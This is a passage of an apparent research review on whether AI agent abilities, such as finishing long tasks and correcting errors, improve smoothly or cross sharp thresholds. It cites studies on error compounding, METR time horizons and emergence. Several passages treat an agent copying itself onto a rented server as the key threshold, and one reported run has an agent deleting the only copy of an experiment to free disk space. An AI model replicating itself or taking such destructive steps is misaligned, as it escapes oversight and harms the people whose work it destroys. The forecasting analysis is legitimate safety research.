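Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They assume that tasks are "weak links", meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If the output of every task except one were infinite, total output would equal the output of that one. In their simulations, automation produces new ideas, which in turn produce more automation, so growth accelerates for decades. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates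 as fast as the computer industry has, the model predicts infinite incomes around 2060, but only when the last weak links disappear. These numbers are preliminary and rest partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks past technologies had automated, a step the economists call "heroic".

Weak links don't delay harm in the same way. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI system with superhuman programming skill and no other remarkable ability could help someone hack the financial system, even while dozens of other tasks delay its economic benefits.

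The last few percent may also be the hardest to forecast. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. He expects the same of physical work. A robot may do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the remaining 1%. Lee thinks a civilisation run by AI would still need tens of millions of people for such jobs, while Cotra considers it plausible that a few thousand would be enough.

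The bottleneck formula fails if people can skip the remaining human work or reorganise the job around it. To test it, a company could record how long each part of a project takes before and after automation. If the formula is right, the project will speed up only as much as the unautomated parts allow, however good the AI becomes at everything else. (How much AI has actually sped up research is a separate, empirical question.)

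### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Under the bottleneck formula, a team that has automated 99% of its work may be a hundred times as fast as before, yet it would produce nothing if its people left. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, April 2026) defines stages of automation by how much output a sector would lose if no humans could work in it any more.

Every major sector would still lose 100% of its output without human workers. On farms, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and everyone would starve. Farms would also lose well over 90% of their yield without the machines. These losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive, so a machine's importance is little evidence that it can work without people.

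A sector reaches adequacy when removing the people would no longer stop all progress, because machines can make some by themselves. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would, though people may still be better at many important subtasks. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess is already there, since adding a human partner to a chess computer raises the cost without improving its play. Cotra gets the six milestones of the title by applying these three stages to both AI research and AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants.

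The loss stays at 100% until the machines reach adequacy, however much they improve before then, because a single essential task that they cannot do at all stops everything. This is the conjunction model again, with people supplying the missing factor.

AI research may reach adequacy without anyone noticing. To find out, a company would have to hand its research over to AI, which at that point would slow its progress to almost nothing. While people were still doing the work, the company's results would look normal. In April, Cotra thought that adequacy had probably not arrived and that research without people would stop within weeks. But Cotra "wouldn't be totally shocked" to learn that it had arrived, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and thought parity might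 follow a couple of years later. At parity, AI research would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

A direct test is possible, though expensive. A company could give a large group of agents a computing budget and a research goal, withhold all human help for several months, and see whether progress continued.

### What makes progress smoother

Several things can turn these sharp curves into gentle ones, but they help less with the abilities that people call decisive.

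Failures on different skills may be correlated. If an agent gets all ten skills right when it understands a job and all ten wrong when it doesn't, a 50% chance on each skill means a 50% chance on the whole job, instead of the 0.1% expected if failures were independent. Real agents presumably fall somewhere in between. Correlation would make a conjunction threshold less sharp for any job, including replication.

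The second column of the table matters more than the third for tasks where nearly complete work has value, which it does not in replication. The second column rises in a straight line, so a customer who pays for each part of a job separately sees steady progress.

When a person supplies five of the ten skills, as in the last column of the table, success becomes common much earlier. Lee expects most robots to work this way for a long time, with a cheap machine doing 90% of a task and a person bringing it the parts. This help makes output grow more gradually, but it does not change the threshold for working without people. It may also hide that threshold, because the combined team keeps improving whether or not the machines are close to working alone.

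The most general source of smoothness is averaging over tasks. Suppose there are a hundred jobs, and AI goes from never completing each one to always completing it within one point on a 100-point scale of skill. If the jobs' thresholds are spread evenly along the scale, the share of jobs AI can do rises by one percentage point for each point of skill. If all the thresholds lie between 60 and 65, the share rises from zero to 100% within those five points. The average rises more steeply when the jobs differ less in difficulty.

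AI Impacts' doubts about a human-competition threshold rest on this variety among tasks. They are reasonable for the economy as a whole, where employers can divide up the work. But replication is a single job, and an average over a hundred other jobs gives little information about when an agent will be able to do it. Researchers can check whether averaging hides thresholds by plotting success on each task separately against a general measure of skill. Steep curves at scattered skill levels would mean that the smooth average hides many small jumps, while gradual curves would mean that there are few jumps to hide.

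## Error compounding and self-correction in long tasks

In the ten-skill example, a job called for each skill once, but long tasks are more repetitive. An agent that spends a day debugging a program takes the same few kinds of step hundreds of times, so its chance of success depends on how often a single step goes wrong and whether it corrects the error in time.

### The horizon formula

If a single mistake ruins the task and steps succeed independently, as the ten skills did, an agent with per-step accuracy p completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H = ln(s)/ln(p), the task length at which the success rate falls to s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to relate single-step accuracy to the length of task a model can finish.

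| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of finishing a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 95% |

This arithmetic is best known as a reason for pessimism. Sinha and colleagues trace their assumptions to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who showed a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a debate in 2023. An autoregressive model writes one small piece of text at a time, each depending on what came before. If every piece has a fixed chance of going wrong, the chance that a long answer is still right shrinks exponentially with its length.

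If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, and cannot recover from an error, its 50% horizon is the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without a mistake. When p is close to 1, this horizon is roughly 0.69/(1−p), so halving the error rate doubles it. A series of models with accuracies of 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% would seem to be stalling on a benchmark of short questions, since each gain is half the one before, but their horizons would be 69, 138 and 277 steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that the exponential growth in time horizons reported in 2025, doubling about every seven months, is compatible with diminishing gains in per-step accuracy.

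Under the formula, a model whose horizon is a quarter of a particular task's length succeeds at it 6% of the time, and one whose horizon is four times the task's length succeeds 84% of the time. Getting from one to the other takes four doublings of the horizon, or 28 months if it doubles every seven months. That is a steep rise, but anyone who tested new models every few months would see it happening.

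### Following a known plan

To test how well models carry out a given plan, Sinha and colleagues set them a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Five of the seven models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below half until turn 69. The models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did either job alone, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

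Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, possibly because the record was getting longer or because it now contained mistakes. To separate the two explanations, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, larger models were more accurate, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. The larger the share of wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy fell. Increasing model size did not eliminate this effect, which they call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

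Earlier errors did not reduce the accuracy of "thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all were. Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary at once. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

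Self-conditioning does not change the horizon formula, because the formula counts a run as failed at its first mistake, and until then the record contains no mistakes to imitate. The effect matters in tasks where an agent can still recover, because it makes the agent less reliable when it has a mistake to fix. Sinha and colleagues estimated that the same pattern appeared in 20%, 33% and 48% of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks, though they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

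### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a skilled human would need for the task. Every agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% time horizon. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

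METR estimates an agent's 50% and 80% horizons by fitting a curve to its results on about 230 tasks of different lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on that measure in March 2026, at just under 12 hours. Ord's model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but the fitted curve gives about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is 0.10 times the 50% horizon. The ratio was similar for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% and 80% horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

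Part of the mismatch comes from the curve-fitting. METR later found that its older method, which produced the Opus 4.5 figures, made the curves too shallow. Models also sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the standard curve flattens to fit those failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths distort the horizons in the same way. After adjusting for those errors, METR got 50% horizons of roughly 7 to 8 hours and 80% horizons of 1.2 to 1.5 hours. Across these refits, including those that used only unpublished tasks, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon ranges from 0.17 to 0.23, which is closer to Ord's prediction but still well below it.

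Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data. This distribution has an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. For every model, k was below 1, typically about 0.6, and it hardly changed as models improved. If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

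A mixture of tasks can make an agent's failure rate seem to decline over time, so the data do not show that agents become more reliable as they settle into a task or that they repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 32 hours on the other half, and never repairs anything. Its overall 50% horizon is 3.7 hours and its 80% horizon is 0.7 hours, a ratio of 0.19. The failure rate seems to decline only because most of the runs that survive the first few hours are on the tasks with the longer half-life.

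Hamilton's figure for people, a k of about 0.37, also makes explanations based on people settling in with their tools look incomplete. It implies that a person with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have an 80% horizon of only about half an hour. This seems more likely to reflect differences in who knows how to do which task than random failures in the first half hour.

With the lower k, success on a task of a given length rises more gradually as the horizon grows. Going from 6% to 84% takes nearly seven doublings of the horizon instead of four. Very high reliability is also much further off. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of about ten minutes, but a k of 0.6 implies it only on tasks of about 37 seconds. Ord warns that such figures are very uncertain. METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a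 99% horizon 20 times as long.

### Repair and runaway errors

The calculation so far assumes that every mistake makes the task fail. If an agent repairs a fraction c of its mistakes before they do lasting harm, its failure rate per step falls from 1−p to (1−p)(1−c). An agent with a per-step accuracy of 99% has a 50% horizon of 69 steps if it repairs none of its mistakes. The horizon rises to 138 steps if it repairs half of them and to 693 if it repairs nine in ten, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

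Improving c therefore works like improving p. The horizon lengthens smoothly, slowly at first and then very fast as c approaches 1. Long tasks don't suddenly become possible at any particular value of c.

When mistakes cause more mistakes, a small change in how often an agent repairs them can determine whether they stay few or keep multiplying. Suppose an agent makes a fresh mistake on 1% of steps, and each unrepaired mistake has a 5% chance per step of producing another, perhaps because later work relies on a wrong file. If the agent has a 6% chance per step of repairing each outstanding mistake, the number outstanding levels off at about one. If that chance is 4%, mistakes multiply faster than the agent can repair them, and about 144 are outstanding after 500 steps.

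Mistakes, like neutrons in a nuclear pile, multiply when each one produces more than one other on average. Whether real agents are near this threshold depends on how quickly their mistakes spread, which varies with the task. A spelling mistake in a report doesn't spread, while a wrong figure in the first table of an analysis may end up in every later table.

### Voting over a million steps

An agent can also remove errors without understanding them, by doing each step several times and taking a vote. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system told a language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and threw away badly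 formed answers. For each move, it kept asking until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

If there are only two candidate answers and the votes are independent, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ), where k is now the required lead. At p = 0.6, a lead of 3 gives the right answer 77% of the time and a lead of 10 gives it 98% of the time. At p = 0.4, the same leads give 23% and 2%. More voting pushes accuracy towards certainty if p is above one half and towards zero if it is below. (When wrong answers are scattered among many possibilities, the right one only has to be more common than any single rival.)

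This is a real threshold, and the gains above it are very large. At p = 0.99, a lead of 3 votes gives a 34% chance of completing all million moves, and a lead of 4 gives a 99% chance.

But voting helps only against mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved results only marginally, far less than step-by-step reasoning did. When a model could not do a turn at all without reasoning, there were few correct answers for voting to select. Models may also repeat the same wrong answer when they see the same flawed record. The Hanoi system avoided both problems because each move was easy and each call started afresh. It also relied on people to divide the job beforehand into tiny steps with answers that a program could compare. Setting up a server can perhaps be divided this way, but nobody knows how to do the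 same for choosing which research idea to pursue.

### Where long runs go wrong

Outside puzzles, agents have to make the plan as well as follow it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no competent agent could skip or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. As tasks grew longer, success generally held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating system and database tasks. Planning mistakes and forgotten instructions became more prominent in longer tasks. In one example, an agent sets a filter for new goods, browses for a long time and then buys a refurbished item.

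A plateau followed by a sharp drop in success means that the failure rate rises with task length, whereas Hamilton found that it falls in METR's data. The two results may be compatible. Wang and colleagues extended tasks within the same family, so their curves mix fewer unlike tasks, and such mixing can make a failure rate seem to fall. If that is the explanation, models could become able to do a particular job more abruptly than METR's pooled curves suggest. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are old by now, but the shape of the curve is still of interest.

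*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of recovery from mistakes. It covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, work at a computer terminal, and biological data analysis. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task only 30.5% of the time. In 38.5% of these runs, the agent never detected a problem, and agents seldom detected one without an error message.

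Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This looks like self-conditioning, but hard tasks would also produce clusters, since an agent working on a task beyond its ability will get many neighbouring steps wrong.

These figures do not suggest runaway growth in errors, since the step after a wrong one was still right about half the time, and new mistakes made up 39% of all mistakes even in the last third of a run. Usually, the agent returned to sensible steps without repairing the damage from the original mistake, and 84.1% of failed runs in the two computing fields ended on a step that looked correct. However, runs in those fields averaged only about 30 steps, which gives errors little time to multiply.

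Recovery from mistakes differed greatly between fields. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the mistakes they had missed. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment, but the tasks and models also differed between fields, so the comparison was not controlled. They describe the recovery results as directional.

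### Does finding the first mistake help?

If agents fail because they miss their first mistake, a second model might be able to find it. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on this task. The best identified the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs, though GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the software runs. The models did better on the biological runs, which averaged only ten steps; the top score there was 63.2%.

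Scout, a small model trained on the human labels, located mistakes better than the much larger models. Using Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench (a set of terminal tasks), from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the biological tasks.

Locating errors helps, though modestly in two of the three fields. The experiment did not test whether an agent that learns of its mistake halfway through can repair it. Choosing among finished attempts also works only if the failed ones do no harm. An agent can try a programming task five times in sealed copies of the same folder, but it cannot take back an email or restore an experiment after deleting the only copy. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk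 space, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

### Correction without outside help

Asking a model to check its own work is an unreliable way to correct errors. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn, some improved at first but then ran out of room for more text. The thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

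*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, reports that correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. In one comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and repaired 26.8% of its mistakes, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly but repaired only 16.7%. After correction, about 5% of the strongest model's answers were still wrong, compared with 25% of GPT-3.5's. The strongest model may have repaired a smaller share because it no longer makes the easy mistakes, and those that remain are harder to spot. If so, the correction rate c could fall while accuracy p rises.

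Direct training has raised the repair rate only a little. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) used another model to judge runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of tool use. About 84% of runs contained at least one mistake. The agent later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every mistake in 14.2% of the runs that had any. Under the formula, a repair rate of 18.7% lengthens the horizon by less than a quarter.

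Li and Cai's training method takes a run that went wrong, restores the environment to a point after the mistake, and gives the agent a hint from a stronger model. The agent continues from there and is rewarded if it does better than in the original run. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised the repair rate for single steps by 2.5 percentage points and the rate of complete recovery by 2.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning had reduced the number of mistakes but hardly changed the share that the agent repaired. Li and Cai studied a small model, and leading models may well do better.

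### A switch or a slope?

This evidence suggests that an agent's ability to correct itself improves gradually. Measured repair rates are low, training moves them by a few points, and under the formula, a gradual rise in c gradually lengthens the horizon. However, none of these studies tracked the repair rate on the same tasks across successive generations of leading models. This is a large gap in the evidence, because the studies could have missed a recent acceleration.

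Changes of method have been more abrupt. Trained reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models without making them larger, and voting let an error-prone model make a million correct moves. A developer can introduce such a method between one release and the next, and the resulting jump in reliability would not show up beforehand in the trend of per-step accuracy.

How well an agent corrects its own errors probably depends as much on the task as on the agent. Someone who starts a program on a rented server finds out within seconds whether it runs, while someone who pursues a mistaken research idea may not discover the mistake for months. If feedback is as important as the software results suggest, agents could correct themselves well enough to copy their own files long before they could be trusted to run a research programme.

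## Sudden abilities in model-scaling experiments

None of the studies of self-correction followed the skill through successive generations of models. Scaling experiments do this for simpler skills. Researchers give the same test to a series of models that differ mainly in size or amount of training, and look at how the scores change across the series.

Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a small piece of text), falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. Researchers disagree about what happens to particular abilities as the loss falls.

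### The early results

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of its dozens of examples is three-digit addition and subtraction. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and then the score rose sharply. Four- and five-digit problems required 175 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

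A larger model may also succeed at a task that seemed to require a new design. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without changing that design.

Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could have hidden gradual progress in their results. On six tasks, larger models assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. This did not let the researchers predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

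### Adding two numbers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. Under exact match, a model that answers 2,724 scores zero, the same as a model that gets every digit wrong. Scoring by digit gives it three out of four.

Suppose a series of models gets each digit of a four-digit answer right 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The average number of correct digits rises in equal steps, from 1.2 to 2.0, 2.8 and 3.6. If errors are independent, the share of completely correct answers rises from 0.8% to 6%, 24% and 66%. The same arithmetic applies to a job that needs several skills at once.

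Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Under exact-match scoring, performance appeared to jump. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them, and the improvement was smooth. They also found that even the smallest model was above chance on exact match once they asked enough questions. This is easy to miss on a short test, because a model that is right 0.8% of the time will score zero on nearly half of all 100-question tests.

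More than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Both rules are very common, so this figure is only limited evidence that the scoring produced the jumps. Stronger evidence comes from Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability a model gives each option. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps.

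### Which score matters

Partial credit removed the jump from the measured scores, but the small models still couldn't add. Counting correct digits is also not obviously a better way to measure addition. If the correct sum is 9,724, the answer 2,724 has one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low, whereas 9,699 has three wrong digits but is only 25 too low. Someone estimating a budget would much prefer 9,699, while someone entering a bank account number would need every digit to be right.

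*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar problem in a word-unscrambling task. The number of wrong tokens barely separated easy questions from hard ones, and it poorly tracked exact match, which is probably the measure people ultimately care about.

The partial-credit result is therefore good evidence against a jump in skill on these tasks, but not against a threshold in task success. If an agent is trying to start a copy of itself on a rented server or finish a simulated cyberattack, the all-or-nothing score measures the actual outcome. The partial score is still useful because it starts to rise earlier and can give warning.

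*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, 2025) studied pass-at-k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and found that the choice of k affects how predictable performance is. An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If failed attempts at replication have no consequences and nobody notices them, the agent becomes dangerous long before it is reliable. If one failure gets the agent shut down, the relevant score is its success rate on a single attempt.

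### Thresholds in training loss

Some abrupt changes still appear when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted test scores against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size.

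On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and Chinese), scores were no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the Brier score and the probability that the model gave the correct option. On both measures, neither exam showed real progress until the loss reached about the same level.

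After that point the scores climbed gradually rather than jumping, but nobody could have forecast the rise from the study's 28 smaller models, which trained on at most 500 billion tokens and stayed close to chance on all four tests. Other developers can't use a loss of 2.2 as a guide either, because loss depends on the training text and on how a program splits it into tokens.

The cause of the bend is unclear. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are simply harder. Models may also have to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions before their scores reflect what they know, but RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and the word problems aren't multiple-choice.

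### Luck in training

Most scaling curves show a single model at each size, since training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which affects details such as the model's starting values. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

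At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could mostly do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. If the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, someone who trains one model at each size is most likely to see two failures followed by two successes, and may conclude that the ability requires a model of the third size.

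This finding limits both earlier positions. The split between the groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score based on loss, so it was not just a result of exact match giving no partial credit. But the size at which a single series of models jumps depends partly on chance. The experiment did have one sharp threshold, a minimum size below which no run succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

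Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different ways and retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, nearly every version scored close to zero. At 10%, some versions still did, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all versions scored around 25% or better. The higher-scoring versions had mostly learned to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, which is a very small skill.

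In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models as such skills appeared. They used saved versions of the Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten training runs at each size. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed tiny, then rose sharply between two saved versions only 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. This rise came earlier on average in larger models, and it never came in some of the smaller ones.

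The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. The task needs one head that attends to the previous token and another that copies. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, they recovered most of the missing performance. The composite skill appeared abruptly once its parts were in place, but the parts also appeared abruptly, so this is not an example of smoothly improving components producing a sudden ability.

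Baherwani and colleagues could make models learn an artificial task smoothly or suddenly by changing the sequence length. With short sequences, models learned smoothly. With longer ones, they made no visible progress for a long time and then improved suddenly, and with the longest they learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered the models' attention towards the right places, the models learned the longest version almost at once. A change of method can evidently remove a barrier that more training had not yet overcome.

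Michaud and colleagues hypothesize that training loss is smooth, even though small skills arrive in jumps, because it averages over a huge number of skills that each arrive at a different time. These results support that hypothesis. An average over many jobs can hide the threshold for each job in the same way.

All this evidence comes from small models and elementary skills. Training a leading model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so it isn't known how much luck matters for such models. Recent work still takes sharp changes seriously. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in continuous measures of what happens inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that sharp changes undermine forecasts of hazardous abilities, but adds that changes inside a model need not coincide with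 changes in its behaviour.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

A steep rise is much less alarming if someone can predict it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 open models on standard tests and found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation. It used these dimensions to predict performance on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including arithmetic and unscrambling words.

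The scores followed smooth S-shaped curves. With so many models, Ruan and colleagues could see the middle of each curve, which was missing from earlier plots of about five models. They could often predict where a curve would steepen by using only models that scored slightly above chance. The predictions they published also held for later models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

They also predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 as agents from those of weaker models. Programming skill was an especially useful predictor. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it covers two models on one agent benchmark and one model on another. Both benchmarks also report only averages over many tasks.

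Some later studies are more pessimistic. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that scaling is predictable in fewer than half of cases, and that sudden breakthroughs, flat lines and reversals are all common. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes extrapolation as difficult even with carefully constructed metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more optimistic, finding that with rigorous tuning, scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters, though researchers must extrapolate them with care.

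The pessimistic results conflict less with Ruan and colleagues' than they seem to, because the predictions start from different information. Ruan and colleagues predicted a model's result on one test from its results on others, and their predictions were much less accurate when they used only the amount of computing power used in training. A developer can use their curves to predict how well a model with given scores on ordinary tests will do as an agent, but not when such a model will exist.

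*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict when agents would reach given levels of performance. It used release dates to predict models' ratings from human votes, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. For January 2026, it forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold (the program around the model) and 87% with the best ones. The gap is more relevant here than either number because a better scaffold can raise scores without any change to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 33% with the paper's simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one, a gain that a curve of skill against model size would miss.

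### From single answers to agents

The results look mostly gradual when researchers vary model size and measure agents directly. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) reports average scores on multi-step research tasks of 20.4% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 32.7% for 4 billion and 48.9% for 30 billion. Scores rose by about six percentage points per doubling of model size in both intervals, though three averages could easily hide jumps on individual tasks.

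*APTBench* (2025) concludes instead that models below a certain size cannot acquire agent skills. But it finds large differences between models of similar size and design, and attributes them mainly to training data. Any minimum size therefore probably changes as the data improve.

Simple tests during training may give an early signal of later abilities. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) tested versions of a model saved during training on 20 simple measures, then gave each version the same further training in using tools. The scores on the simple measures predicted how well versions left out of the calibration would use tools after the further training. A new training recipe would need a new calibration.

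The lesson about scoring applies fairly well to agents, and probably matters more for them, because an agent may need to get hundreds of steps right, while a sum needs only four correct digits. But partial credit is harder to define for an agent than for a sum, which has one correct answer. An agent can reach its goal by many routes, so an evaluator who awards points for milestones has to guess which ones matter.

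The exact thresholds carry over poorly to recent systems, because most of these experiments varied model size or the early training in which a model learns to predict text, while much recent progress has come from reasoning, further training on tasks and better scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models might exceed even their higher forecasts. To look for thresholds in agents, evaluators would have to run each task often enough to tell a 1% success rate from zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, also recommends accounting for difficulty before claiming emergence, because pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold.

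## The length of tasks AI agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, keeps the longest record of how well AI agents perform on whole tasks. It runs each task only about six times per model, which is far too few to distinguish a 1% success rate from zero. But it has applied much the same measure to models released from 2019 to late 2026, so a jump in the skill that long tasks require should be easier to see in its record than anywhere else.

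### How METR measures a time horizon

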